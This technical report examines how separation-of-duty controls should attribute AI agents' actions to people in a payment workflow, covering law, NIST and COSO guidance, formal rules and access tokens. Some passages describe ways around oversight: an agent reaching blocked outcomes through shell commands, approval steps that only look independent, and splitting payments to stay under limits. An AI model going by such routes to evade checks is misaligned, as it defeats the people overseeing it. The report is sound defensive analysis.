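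The company therefore has to consider every way Olga could steer a payment. Chen and colleagues show how a restriction can fail when it blocks only one route. They tested OpenCode, a coding agent, on 599 possible outcomes, such as deleting a file outside its workspace. Its planning mode blocks the usual tool for editing files but still lets the agent run commands that edit them. The agent could bring about the same 537 outcomes in planning mode as in its ordinary building mode. Similarly, stopping Olga from editing the approving agent's instructions does little good if she can still change the bank details that the agent consults.

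A check inside the agent's program may not constrain Olga either. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* points out that the team that maintains the agent also maintains such checks. If that is Olga's team, she may be able to change the agent and weaken the check at the same time. A cautious company would count an operator as a party until someone showed that she could not steer individual payments.

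Under the narrower rule, Olga does not count if she cannot steer any one payment, even if she has pointed both agents to the same faulty supplier file. The rule protects against a dishonest operator but not against a mistake that affects both agents. To catch such a mistake, the company needs Bob or his agent to check the details against a different source.

### Recording who acted and counting people

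AWS and the identity vendors can be right to recommend separate agent identities even though the agent rule performs badly in the table. An agent identity helps a company record which account took a step, whereas separation of duty depends on how many people were behind the steps. A log entry such as "finance-agent-3, acting for Alice" can serve both purposes.

AWS recommends this kind of record. In its design, an agent working for a user carries its own identity and information about the user, but never uses the user's credentials. Auth0 also wants systems to record the agent as the actor and the user as the person it acts for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a similar principle, that people should be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorization. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability,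 uses the term "thin identity" for a link between an AI's actions and the humans behind it. Without that link, nobody can assess whether a human was negligent.

The combined rule also needs Olga's name. Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent's identity to a named person who oversees its configuration. A company that did this and logged the user for each task could produce a record naming the agent, Alice and Olga.

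The enforcement point still needs a rule for which of those names to compare. A payment system built for human employees probably compares account names. If the company gives its agents their own accounts and changes nothing else, it has adopted the agent rule without deciding to. The change could weaken the control, because the system would no longer detect Alice's name on both steps in pattern 1.

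Counting agents as participants can also make oversight look stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues count every human and every AI agent separately to measure how control is divided within a system. When they tested Google's coding agent Gemini CLI in its least supervised mode, an outcome required 1.013 participants on average. Adding an AI reviewer raised the average to 1.993, but the user still had to confirm only seven of the 552 outcomes the system could bring about. In one mode of OpenAI's Codex, 279 of 597 outcomes required two participants, the AI assistant and the user who approved its request. If the same user gave the assistant its task, only one person was involved.

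The same is true of an approval step in Auth0's *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026). When a customer-support agent tries to issue a refund above its limit, the system sends the amount and recipient to the user's phone, and the agent cannot proceed until the user agrees. This helps protect against an agent that has misunderstood its task. But if the company used this step for payments and sent the request to Alice, she would be confirming a payment she had requested herself, and Bob would still need to approve it.

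## What do the law and control standards say about whose act it is?

Commercial law deals with who is bound by an agent's act, or liable for it, towards people outside the company. It fairly clearly attributes the act to the person or company that uses the agent, never to the agent itself. Control standards deal with which employee the act is attributed to inside the company when a rule requires two employees. They require separation between individuals, but the US government's main catalog of security controls has no rule for steps that AI agents take.

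### Who is bound towards outsiders

Suppose the supplier in the example is genuine, and Alice's agent placed the $48,000 order by exchanging messages with the supplier's sales program. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute, the company could not refuse to pay on the ground that no employee read the order. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Act, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14 of the Act, which the Maine Legislature enacted as *§9414. Automated transaction*, lets two programs form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing. The official comment says the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machines.

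Section 9 covers whose act it was. An electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the supplier can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The comment gives three examples of a purchase order that carries a person's name. The person types the name, an authorized employee types it, or the person's computer adds it when an inventory report triggers an order. The order is attributable to the person in all three cases. Since "person" includes corporations, the company in the example would owe the supplier the money. (The Act excludes bank transfers, so other law determines whether the bank was right to send it.)

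The Act was written for simpler programs that could act only within preset instructions, with the expectation that courts would adapt because artificial intelligence might change this. The newer Model Law on Automated Contracting explicitly covers AI systems. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, published it with a guide for legislators after adopting it in July 2024. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. Without one, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry out the action, even if the outcome was unexpected.

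An optional article makes an exception to this. When Alice's agent orders 48,000 chairs instead of 48, the supplier cannot hold the company to the order if the company could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

Courts and tribunals have also declined to treat software as a responsible party. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

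### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, called the "principal", and under that person's control. (Computer security uses the word "principal" differently.) Alice and Bob are the company's legal agents when they do their jobs. They owe it a duty of loyalty, and it can sue them if they breach that duty.

An AI agent has no legal personality and cannot agree to anything or owe anyone loyalty. The official comment to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act describes what the Act calls an "electronic agent" as a tool of the person who uses it. UNCITRAL takes the same view, and avoided the word "decision" in parts of the Model Law so as not to imply that automated systems have a will of their own. But a company that sells AI can be a legal agent. Blycha and colleagues cite *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US court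 allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent.

Legally, then, Alice's AI agent is a tool used by the company's human agent. The Model Law attributes the tool's action to a person, and ordinary agency law, which the Model Law leaves in place, determines whether that person's act binds the company.

Agency law also has a rule that resembles separation of duty. A legal agent may not act for both sides of a deal unless both sides know the relevant facts and consent. For example, a broker hired to find a buyer the cheapest supplier may not secretly work for one of the suppliers. This rule does not bar one AI agent from serving both Alice and Bob, as in pattern 4, because the AI agent has no duty of loyalty to divide between them, and they are on the same side, since both work for the company.

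For the same reason, Alice would not break this rule merely by preparing and approving a payment to a genuine supplier. She would break it if she had invented the supplier, because she would then secretly be on both sides of the deal. Agency law would let the company sue her after the money was gone, whereas separation of duty is meant to prevent the payment.

### Why binding the company does not identify the employee

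It doesn't matter to the supplier whether Alice, Bob or Olga was behind the order, because all three work for the company and the company owes the money in any case. A court can therefore often decide the supplier's claim without determining which of them it was, but the payment system has to determine that.

An internal rule can matter in court if it limits an employee's authority. Even then, an employee who breaks the rule can bind the company if the company gave an outsider, such as a supplier, good reason to believe that the employee had authority. The supplier can then win in court even though the payment should have failed the company's own check.

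UNCITRAL's criteria can help a court choose between two companies, but they would not settle the matter inside one company either. Its guide recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the particular action, and who benefited. In the example, these factors don't all point to the same person, because Olga deployed the agent and controlled its settings, Alice asked for this payment, and the company received the goods. Choosing only the strongest link could also weaken the control. If the payment system recorded only Alice for the preparation, it would not detect that Olga could steer both steps.

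More fundamentally, Section 14 was written so that a contract is valid even if nobody reviewed it, while separation of duty exists to ensure that somebody reviews the transaction. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to determine what people intend or know when an automated system acts for them, but left the matter to judges. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. Even such a rule could not establish that Bob had looked at the invoice in pattern 6.

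Under article 10 of the Model Law, though, a party that fails to comply with a legal rule cannot escape the consequences merely because it used an automated system. If a law required two people to authorize a certain payment, a company could not defend itself by pointing out that its software had skipped one of the authorizations. The wording of that law would determine whether an agent's approval satisfied the requirement.

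Blycha and colleagues argue that there is a "legal attribution gap" even when agents deal with outsiders. Current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the act or whether the permission was validly granted. Whether it was validly granted also matters inside a company. A valid credential shows that Bob's agent was able to approve the payment, but not that the company allowed Bob to delegate his approval.

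They propose a registry that ties each agent to one or more identified legal persons, along with automatic checks of the agent's legal authority whenever it acts. This could help a supplier find out whom to sue. But a company is also a legal person, and if an entry named only the company, the company's payment system could not use it to determine whether to count a step as Alice's or Olga's.

### What NIST's control requires

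The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a catalog of security controls called SP 800-53. Federal agencies use it, and many companies follow it voluntarily. Its separation of duty control, AC-5, is in the recommended sets for systems where a failure would do moderate or severe harm. AC-5, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-5 Separation Of Duties*, requires an organization to identify and document the "duties of individuals requiring separation" and to define access rights that support the separation. According to Open Security Architecture, a website that catalogs security controls, the fifth revision of SP 800-53 introduced the wording about individuals' duties.

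NIST's explanation of the control is looser and describes dividing functions among "different individuals or roles", as quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*. The control's stated purpose is to reduce the risk that someone abuses their privileges without colluding with anyone. Reading "roles" to mean that a preparing agent and an approving agent are enough fits poorly with that purpose, because in pattern 3 Alice invokes both agents and needs no accomplice.

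NIST also recommends that the people who administer access rights not administer audit functions. If Olga decides what the agents may do in the payment system, someone else should therefore be in charge of the logs that record what they did. NIST adds that violations can span several systems, so a company should not examine the payment system alone. For example, Alice's agent might create the supplier in one system and approve the payment in another.

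Organizations rely on other controls in the catalog to enforce AC-5. The ones Open Security Architecture lists cover accounts, access and identity. One of them, IA-12, is identity proofing, which means checking that people are who they claim to be before giving them an account. This can establish that the account named "Bob" belongs to Bob, but not whether a step taken by "finance-agent-3" should count as Bob's, Alice's or Olga's.

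AC-5 contains no rule for attributing an AI agent's actions to a person under separation of duty, and neither do the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act or the Model Law. A company that follows AC-5 therefore has to set its own rule when it documents which duties to separate. It would be safest to write that rule in terms of people, since the control refers to individuals and is meant to make abuse impossible without an accomplice.

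### NIST's unfinished work on agents

NIST plans to adapt its catalog to AI through overlays, which are sets of controls selected and adjusted for a particular kind of system. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), lists five proposed uses, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on October 20, 2026, under an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government language.

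As of that update, NIST had posted an annotated outline for only the predictive AI overlay, in January 2026. The single-agent and multi-agent overlays were still proposals. Companies therefore don't yet have a NIST overlay that explains how to apply AC-5 when an agent takes one of the steps.

A separate NIST project addresses attribution more directly. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to handle authority when an agent acts on someone's behalf, and how to tie an agent's identity to a human's so that a person can authorize what it does. They also asked how to trace an agent's actions back to a human authorization so that the person cannot later deny it.

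Good answers to these questions would give a payment system much of the information it needs, but the concept paper does not mention separation of duty. A link to a human is not enough to separate duties, because in pattern 2 both steps lead back to Alice.

Booth and colleagues also want to link users to the agents that act for them while keeping a separate record of what each agent does, much as AWS recommends. But they say little about people like Olga, who configure an agent without making the individual request.

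The proposed project would begin with agents used inside organizations, where companies have more control over the agents and the systems they reach. The suggested uses are everyday office work, security, and software development, so the first demonstrations may not include payments. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the program note for a conference talk by one of the paper's authors. In November 2026, the note still described the project as planned.

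### What COSO adds for accounting

COSO's 2026 guidance recommends separating the ability to configure an AI tool from the authority to approve or review its output. If the company followed this, Olga could not approve payments that her own agent had prepared. The recommendation would not stop Alice from approving them, because she only uses the agent and does not configure it.

One of COSO's examples is an agent that matches accounting records. It posts a match on its own only if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the match breaks no company policy. It sends everything else to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold. This is a form of separation of duty for the agent's settings, but individual postings can go through without anyone reviewing them. The example does not attribute those postings to any employee. A similar rule could stop Olga from raising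 her agent's approval limit on her own.

COSO notes that companies still need the usual separation of duty in their accounting and operations software, which it leaves to earlier guidance. So the payment system should still require a preparer and a different approver, and the company needs a way to decide who counts as each when an agent performs a step.

The guidance is more helpful on how much weight Bob's approval should carry as evidence. According to COSO, if a manager approves an accounting entry using only the AI's output, the company is relying on the AI as part of its control over financial reporting. It should then keep evidence of the agent's instructions, settings and model version, and of how people chose samples and resolved exceptions. The company may need less evidence about the AI if the manager repeats the AI's work, at least on a sample, and documents the review. An auditor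 could use such records to judge how much Bob's signature adds, even if the log correctly names him as the approver.

COSO is a private body whose guidance is not law. Banks and listed companies must also meet the requirements of their supervisors and auditors. The accounting firm Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* advises companies to set the level of human review, approval and separation of duty for each use of AI according to its risk. A company might reasonably let an agent approve a $40 printer paper order but require two people for a $48,000 payment to a new supplier.

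## How can the rule be written so that software can check it?

Software can check the combined rule by recording the set of people who could determine each step and comparing it with the sets for earlier, conflicting steps. Researchers have long studied similar rules for workflow systems, the software that passes a task from one employee to the next. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats this research as relevant to AI agents because security can depend on who performs which task and in what order, as well as on who holds which permission. To fit the payment example, the workflow researchers' notation needs to compare people instead of accounts and allow more than one person per step.

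### From different accounts to different people

*On the Workflow Satisfiability Problem with Class-Independent Constraints* (Crampton, Gagarin and colleagues, 2018) describes a workflow by its steps, its users and a list of the steps each user may take. A plan assigns one user to every step, and π(s) is the user assigned to step s. The constraint (s, s′, ≠) holds if π(s) and π(s′) are different users. For the payment, the company would write (prepare, approve, ≠). A history-based system can apply the same constraint to its log by reading π(s) as whoever took step s.

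The result of the check depends on what counts as a user. Crampton and colleagues mention that "a software agent acting under the control of a human user" may trigger a step, but their model doesn't represent agents separately from users. If the company lists accounts as users, including its agents' accounts, then (prepare, approve, ≠) only requires that different accounts perform the two steps, and Alice can approve a payment she prepared by using finance-agent-3.

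The same paper offers a way to compare people instead. An equivalence relation, written ~, puts each user in exactly one class, and constraints can refer to these classes. In the paper's example, an organization wants two steps of a purchase taken by different users from the same department. The notation also works if the "users" are accounts and u ~ v means that the same person is responsible for accounts u and v. The rule for the payment becomes (prepare, approve, ≁), which requires the account that prepares the payment and the account that approves it to be in different classes. Alice's everyday account, her forgotten one and an agent account that only she controls are all in one class, so none of them can approve what another prepared. This puts Simon and Zurko's proposal to group accounts by owner into a form that software can check.

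Crampton and colleagues call such constraints class-independent. The outcome depends only on which steps are performed by the same class, not on which class or which of its members performed them. If Carol, a treasury clerk, replaced Alice throughout and used any of her own accounts, the system would reach the same decision. The software therefore needs only a table that matches each account to a person.

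That table gives wrong results when an account must be attributed to two people. Suppose Alice invokes finance-agent-3 and Olga can steer it. The agent's account then belongs in both Alice's class and Olga's, but an equivalence relation allows it only one, so the two classes merge. If Olga also runs an agent for Bob, his class merges with theirs. The system then treats Alice, Bob and Olga as one person and refuses Bob's approval even when he and Alice both do their work by hand. The table also can't represent the shared agent in pattern 4, which works for Alice on one task and for Bob on the next.

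### A set of people for each step

Both problems go away if the system attaches people to events instead of accounts. An event e is one recorded attempt to take a step, and α(e) is the set of people who could each have determined that step on their own. (How the system learns α(e) from credentials and logs is a separate problem.) The system permits e only if two conditions hold:

1. α(e) contains at least one person.
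2. For every earlier permitted event e′ on a conflicting step of the same transaction, α(e) ∩ α(e′) = ∅, meaning that the two sets have nobody in common.

This report derives the rule for the payment example. Its closest precedent is the work of Bergé and colleagues, who write A(r) for the set of users authorized to use a resource r. Their strong form of separation of duty requires that A(r) and A(r′) have no user in common, while their weak form requires only that the two sets differ. If every set contains exactly one user, both forms are equivalent to the ordinary ≠ constraint. With agents, only the strong form is safe, because the weak form allows the sets {Alice} and {Alice, Olga} even though Alice could determine both steps. Bergé and colleagues also require every set to have at least one member, so that a constraint cannot hold just because a set is empty.

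*ContextNest*, which requires a document's publisher to differ from its author, also uses the letter α, but its α(v) is the single author of version v. In the design's "governed" mode, if α(v) were a set that included the person behind an agent, Alice could no longer publish a draft that her agent wrote for her. In the other mode, one author may write and publish in a single step.

### The rule applied to the payment

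Suppose Alice is covering for Bob and has approval rights for the week. She asks finance-agent-3 to prepare the $48,000 payment. Olga runs the agent and can steer individual payments.

| Event | Step | Who acted | α(e) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prepare | finance-agent-3, for Alice | {Alice, Olga} | Permitted, since there is no earlier step |
| 2 | Approve | Alice | {Alice} | Refused, since Alice is in the set for event 1 |
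| 3 | Approve | Bob, back early | {Bob} | Permitted, since Bob is not in the set for event 1 |

Event 2 is an example of pattern 2, and a comparison of account names would have allowed it. The refused attempt stays in the log, but the system ignores it in later comparisons because it did not change the payment. Otherwise, an employee whose attempt to edit a payment was refused could lose the right to approve it.

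Crampton and Sellwood (2018), in *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching*, show how to build this memory into an access control system. The system keeps a graph of users, objects and the relationships between them. After each decision, it adds a link from the user to the object, labeled with the action and whether the system allowed it. Under their separation rule, a user who has taken one of several restricted actions on an object may repeat it but may not take any of the others. To handle α(e), the system could add a link for every person in the set. Event 1 would link both Alice and Olga to the payment, and the system would refuse an approval if anyone in the approval's set already had such a link.

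In their own example, the person who adds a supplier to a finance system should not approve that supplier's invoices. This involves two objects, the supplier and the invoice, but the separation rule covers actions on a single object. If Alice adds the supplier and Bob prepares the payment, a rule that covers only the payment lets Alice approve it. The company could treat adding a new supplier as a step in the first payment to that supplier. Alternatively, the system could follow links in the graph from the payment to the supplier, and then to whoever added the supplier.

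Researchers are now building history-based checks for AI agents as well. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey several, including a system by Palumbo and colleagues that evaluates policies over a graph of events. Those policies are in Datalog, a language of if-then rules about recorded facts. In that style, the second condition for the payment could look like this:

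```
refuse(E2) :- approve(E2, T), prepare(E1, T), permitted(E1),
              determines(P, E1), determines(P, E2).
```

The system refuses approval E2 of transaction T if some person P could determine both E2 and a permitted preparation E1 of T. Zhou and Zhang note that history-based checks work only for actions that the monitor observes. If an agent can change the supplier's bank details in another system, the log must record that change too.

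Timing can also cause a problem. Suppose Bob corrects the account number in one window and approves the payment in another. If the system checks both requests before it records either, both pass, because neither is in the history yet. The system therefore has to check and record each request as a single operation. Zhou and Zhang mention a similar condition for Bounded Agents, a system that uses session history to reject forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee depends on the system admitting actions one at a time.

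The other problem is a change after approval. If Alice's agent replaces the bank details after Bob has approved them, the set for the change is {Alice, Olga}, which has nobody in common with {Bob}. The rule permits the change, and the money goes to an account that Bob never checked. So the system also needs a rule that it releases the money only if a valid approval came after the last change.

### Why overlapping sets cause trouble

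When each step has one person, the system can group the steps by person. If the same person took steps 1 and 2, and the same person took steps 2 and 3, then one person took all three. This reasoning fails when each step has a set of people instead. Suppose three steps have the sets {Alice}, {Alice, Bob} and {Bob}. The first overlaps with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third have nobody in common. Overlap is therefore not transitive, so the system cannot use it to sort the steps into classes.

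This matters little for a single decision, because the system can compare the new set with each earlier one. It matters more over a whole transaction, because the result can depend on the order of the steps. Suppose all three steps conflict with one another. If the steps with {Alice} and {Bob} come first, the system permits both and refuses the third. If the step with {Alice, Bob} comes first, the system refuses the other two. The shared agent in pattern 4 could easily produce a set like {Alice, Bob} if the log doesn't show which person it was serving.

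Olga causes a more serious problem if she runs all the agents and can steer individual payments. Her name is then in the set for every agent step, so any two of those sets overlap, and Bob's agent cannot approve what Alice's agent prepared. The company could use an agent for only one step in any group of steps that all conflict with one another, unless it appointed separate operators or kept Olga from steering individual payments.

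Adding a name to a set can turn a permission into a refusal, but never the reverse. When it is unclear whether someone could have determined a step, the cautious choice is therefore to include them, although this blocks some honest payments. If the company can't tell from the log whom the shared agent served, the cautious set is {Alice, Bob, Olga}, and Bob can no longer approve a payment that only Alice had worked on. With better records, the company could safely remove his name.

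### Rules that require three people

Some transactions need more than two people, as in Sandhu's example of the check. Suppose the company adds a third step to the payment, in which Carol releases the money, and requires three people overall. The system can check this by counting the different names when each step has one person, but counting gives the wrong answer when a step has a set of people.

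If the sets for the three steps are {Alice}, {Alice, Olga} and {Olga, Bob}, three names appear, but two people could determine every step: Alice the first two and Olga the third. A better test than counting names is to find the smallest group that has at least one member in every step's set. If the rule requires k people, that group must have at least k members. The table applies this test, which this report derives, to four versions of the three-step payment, each containing three names.

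| Prepare | Approve | Release | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Alice} | {Bob} | {Carol} | 3 |
| {Alice} | {Alice, Olga} | {Olga, Bob} | 2, such as Alice and Olga |
| {Alice, Bob} | {Bob, Olga} | {Alice, Olga} | 2, any two of the three |
| {Alice, Olga} | {Olga} | {Bob, Olga} | 1, Olga |

In the last row, Olga could have sent the money by herself, although the log also mentions Alice and Bob.

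The test covers both of the older definitions of history-based separation of duty. Simon and Zurko forbid one person from performing every step, so the smallest group must have at least two members. Sandhu's version requires a different person for each of three steps, so the group must have three. The smallest group has as many members as there are steps only if no two sets overlap, because a person in two sets could cover both steps. The rule that compares each step with every earlier one is therefore the strictest case, in which all the steps conflict and each needs its own person.

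Bergé and colleagues discuss a similar requirement from Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, which says that no group smaller than a given size may together be authorized for every item on a list. They suggest expressing it as a minimum total number of users authorized for any item on the list. This works if each item has one user, but not if several users share an item. In the second row of the table, three users are authorized in total, but two of them can cover every step.

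The third row shows another way to get a translation wrong. *Constraint Expressions and Workflow Satisfiability* (Crampton and Gutin, 2018) expresses the rule that no single user may perform every step as a requirement that at least two steps have different users. With one person per step, the two are equivalent. A programmer might adapt this to sets of people by requiring at least two steps whose sets don't overlap. In the third row every pair of sets overlaps, so the adapted rule would refuse the payment, even though no one person could have determined all three steps.

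Finding the smallest group is called the hitting set problem. It is hard for computers when there are many sets, but a payment has only a few. If each of three steps has a set of four people, there are at most 12 names and 66 possible pairs, and a computer can test them all almost instantly.

The system can detect a problem before the last step, because each new step increases the size of the smallest group by at most one. After the first two steps in the second row, {Alice} and {Alice, Olga}, the smallest group is Alice alone. The one remaining step can raise the size to two at most, but the company requires three. The system can therefore refuse the second step, and someone else can take it before anyone spends time on the third.

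The test doesn't require real names either. *Valued Authorization Policy Existence Problem* (2021) shows that, for constraints that don't depend on who the users are, it is enough to know how many users are authorized for each exact combination of resources. In the second row of the table, one person could determine steps 1 and 2, another steps 2 and 3, and a third only step 3. This is enough to work out that two people suffice. A company that wanted to keep employees' names out of its payment system could use pseudonyms, as long as each person had the same pseudonym everywhere.

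α(e) lists only people who could determine a step alone, so it misses people who could do so only together. Suppose Olga and a colleague could rewrite the approving agent's instructions together, but not alone. Neither belongs in α(e) on that ground, yet together they could get the approval. To count such cases, the system would have to record groups as well as individuals, as Chen and colleagues do when they look for the smallest groups that can bring about an outcome.

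### Can anyone still finish the payment?

A system that checks each step only against earlier ones can leave a payment that nobody can approve. Suppose Alice and Bob may both prepare payments, but only Bob is available to approve them. If Bob prepares a payment, the system permits it because no earlier step conflicts with his, but the rule then bars him from approving it and nobody else is available to do so.

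Crampton and colleagues call a workflow satisfiable if every step can be assigned to an authorized user while meeting all the constraints. Crampton and Gutin describe how to apply this test while a transaction is under way. The system keeps the steps already taken, adds the requested step and checks whether the rest can still be assigned. If the rest can't be assigned, it refuses the request. Here it would stop Bob from preparing the payment and leave that step to Alice.

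With agents, the plan has to specify how someone will take a step as well as who will take it. If Olga runs all the agents and can steer them, there are four ways for Alice and Bob to divide the payment:

- Alice and Bob both work by hand, giving {Alice} and {Bob}.
- Alice uses an agent and Bob works by hand, giving {Alice, Olga} and {Bob}.
- Alice works by hand and Bob uses an agent, giving {Alice} and {Bob, Olga}.
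- Both use agents, giving {Alice, Olga} and {Bob, Olga}.

Only the last fails. But if Bob is on holiday and has left approvals to his agent, the payment can go through only if Alice prepares it by hand, assuming the company accepts approvals from Bob's agent at all. A system that checked in advance whether the payment could still be approved would block her agent from preparing it and could show her the reason.

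The check can't drop names from α(e), although workflow planners can drop users in a similar setting. Bergé and colleagues prove that if some choice of authorized users satisfies a set of strong separation constraints, then so does a choice with only one user per resource, so a planner can ignore larger sets. Planners can do this because administrators decide whom to authorize and can remove a user from the list. But α(e) lists who could determine a step, so deleting Olga's name would make the payment pass the check without taking away her power over it.

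The steps may also depend on the amount. Crampton and Gutin consider a purchasing process in which only orders above a threshold need a second signature on delivery. They propose checking each route through such a process separately, because it may be possible to complete one route but not another. If the company lets an agent approve payments below $10,000 and requires Bob for larger ones, his absence blocks only the larger ones. But Alice could then get around the rule by splitting the $48,000 into five payments of $9,600, because a rule that looks at one transaction at a time would not connect them.

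Looking ahead can take a lot of computation. If any of 100 employees may take each step, there are 10,000 ways to assign two steps, which a computer can check quickly. Bergé and colleagues cite a loan process with 13 steps, which would have 10²⁶ possible assignments. According to Crampton and Gutin, Wang and Li showed that the problem is hard in general. For constraints on users and classes, Crampton and colleagues give a method whose running time grows steeply with the number of steps but not with the number of employees. It was much faster than a standard general-purpose solver in many of the difficult cases they tested. However, the method has to sort steps into groups taken by the same user or class, which is not possible when sets overlap. For a payment with two or three steps, trying every assignment is good enough.

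### Does a policy algebra require a different approver?

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) solves the related problem of keeping an approval requirement in force when one agent hands work to another. It defines rules for combining the two agents' policies, which keep the stricter security profile, the smaller budget and only the tools that both agents may use. Each policy also has a yes-or-no flag for human approval, and the combined flag is "yes" if either agent's flag is "yes". The paper proves that if any agent in a chain needs approval for an action, the whole chain does. If Alice's agent needs approval to make a payment, it cannot avoid the requirement by passing the job to an agent with looser rules.

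However, the algebra's algorithm checks only whether there is evidence of approval. The system identifies the user who started the task and can record who approved it, but no rule requires them to be different people. Alice could therefore start the payment through an agent, approve it herself and satisfy the algebra.

Tripathi and colleagues tested the algebra on 842 actions that violated a policy. It prevented 798 (94.8 percent) from going ahead unrestricted, compared with 565 for a system based on job roles and lists of permitted tools. It also interfered with 4.2 percent of legitimate actions, twice the rate of the simpler system. These results don't show whether the algebra enforces separation of duty, because none of the nine kinds of violation tested involved people approving their own requests. The 798 also include 121 actions that the algebra stopped by asking for approval, which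 the researchers counted as successes regardless of who would approve them.

The algebra could be extended to cover this. Alongside the approval flag, each call could carry the set of people able to determine it. When one agent calls another, the system would combine their sets, keeping every name. If Alice invokes an agent that Olga runs, and that agent calls one with a different operator, the set would contain Alice, Olga and the second operator. The system would accept an approval only if the approval's set and the call's set had nobody in common. The paper already combines audit requirements by keeping everything on either list, so adding these sets would not affect its proofs about how policies combine. The extension is this report's own proposal and has not been tested.

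Combining every name would sometimes be too strict. Suppose Bob runs a small agent that looks up exchange rates, and Alice's agent calls it while preparing the payment. Bob's name would be added to the set, so he could no longer approve the payment, although he had no real influence over where the money went. As with Olga, the company could leave him out once someone had checked that he could not steer a payment.

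Even a correct rule depends on correct records. Tripathi and colleagues divide the risk that a system permits an unsafe action into the chance that its information is wrong and the chance that it decides wrongly when its information is right. Their proofs address only wrong decisions, and they attribute the remaining failures in their test to wrong information, such as mislabeled documents and missing risk labels. The rule for α(e) can fail in the same way. If Alice has an agent prepare the payment and the record names only Olga, the set for the preparation is {Olga}. When Alice then approves the payment, the set for the approval is {Alice}, and the system finds no overlap.

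## Do access tokens and logs show the person behind an agent?

Access tokens and logs show the person behind an agent only if the company has set them up to. An access token is the credential a program sends with a request to another system, and the payment system can log only the names it receives. If the token contains Alice's name, the system can reject her agent's approval of a payment she prepared, but if it contains only the agent's name, nothing in the token connects the approval to her. The current standard has no field for an agent's operator, so Olga's name has to come from another source.

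### What an access token contains

An authorization server issues access tokens after checking who a user or program is and deciding what it may do. In a common format, a token is a list of facts, called claims, which the server signs so that any change can be detected. The claim `sub` (subject) identifies the party whose rights the token carries, `aud` (audience) identifies the system that should accept it, and `scope` lists the permitted actions. Anyone who holds a bearer token, the simplest kind, can use it without further proof.

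An agent working for Alice may need to exchange its token for one that the payment system will accept. Jones and colleagues standardized this process, called token exchange, in RFC 8693. The agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Alice, and can add an actor token, which represents the agent. If it sends both, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both Alice and the agent. If it sends only the subject token, the new token looks like one of Alice's own.

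### Three tokens for the same approval

Suppose Alice has approval rights while she covers for Bob. She prepares the $48,000 payment under her own login, and finance-agent-3 then approves it at her request. The payment system receives one of three tokens, depending on how the company set up the agent. The examples leave out the issuer, expiry time and signature.

With impersonation, only Alice appears:

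```json
{
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "aud": "payments.company.example",
  "scope": "payments:approve"
}
```

The enforcement point can detect this self-approval because Alice is both the preparer in the history and the subject of the token. But it can't detect that an agent sent the approval, so a company could not use this token to stop agents from approving payments.

Some tokens also carry a `client_id`, which identifies the software registered to request them. It does not reliably identify the agent, because several agents can share one registration and a request can pass through other services (McGuinness 2026, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*).

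With delegation, Alice is the subject and her agent appears in a separate claim, `act`, for the actor:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "finance-agent-3" },
  "aud": "payments.company.example",
  "scope": "payments:approve"
}
```

Here the enforcement point can detect the self-approval if it compares the token's subject with the preparer. If it instead treats the actor as the approver, it compares finance-agent-3 with Alice, finds two different names and releases the payment. The same token can therefore support either the user rule or the agent rule, so the company has to choose which field its payment system reads.

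The third possibility is that the agent uses a credential of its own:

```json
{
  "sub": "finance-agent-3",
  "aud": "payments.company.example",
  "scope": "payments:approve"
}
```

The enforcement point cannot detect the self-approval from this token, because no person appears in it. The token is accurate, since the agent did use its own approval rights, but it does not record Alice's request. Looking up who is responsible for finance-agent-3 would produce Olga's name, not Alice's. In a draft on the IETF site about identifying individual running copies of an agent, the copy likewise appears as the actor when a user has delegated to it and as the subject when it acts for itself.

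Even the delegation token doesn't show who asked for the approval. Its subject is the person whose rights the agent uses, who may not be the requester. In pattern 4, the shared agent may use Bob's rights to act on Alice's request. The token then lists Bob as subject and the agent as actor, and the payment goes out because Bob is not the preparer. In pattern 6 the token looks the same, and it doesn't show whether Bob ever saw the invoice. The combined rule needs the requester's name, so the payment system has to get it from somewhere else.

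### When one agent calls another

Agents also pass work to each other. Suppose finance-agent-3 doesn't approve the payment itself but calls approval-agent-7, which does. RFC 8693 lets the authorization server record this by placing one `act` claim inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "approval-agent-7",
    "act": { "sub": "finance-agent-3" }
  },
  "aud": "payments.company.example",
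  "scope": "payments:approve"
}
```

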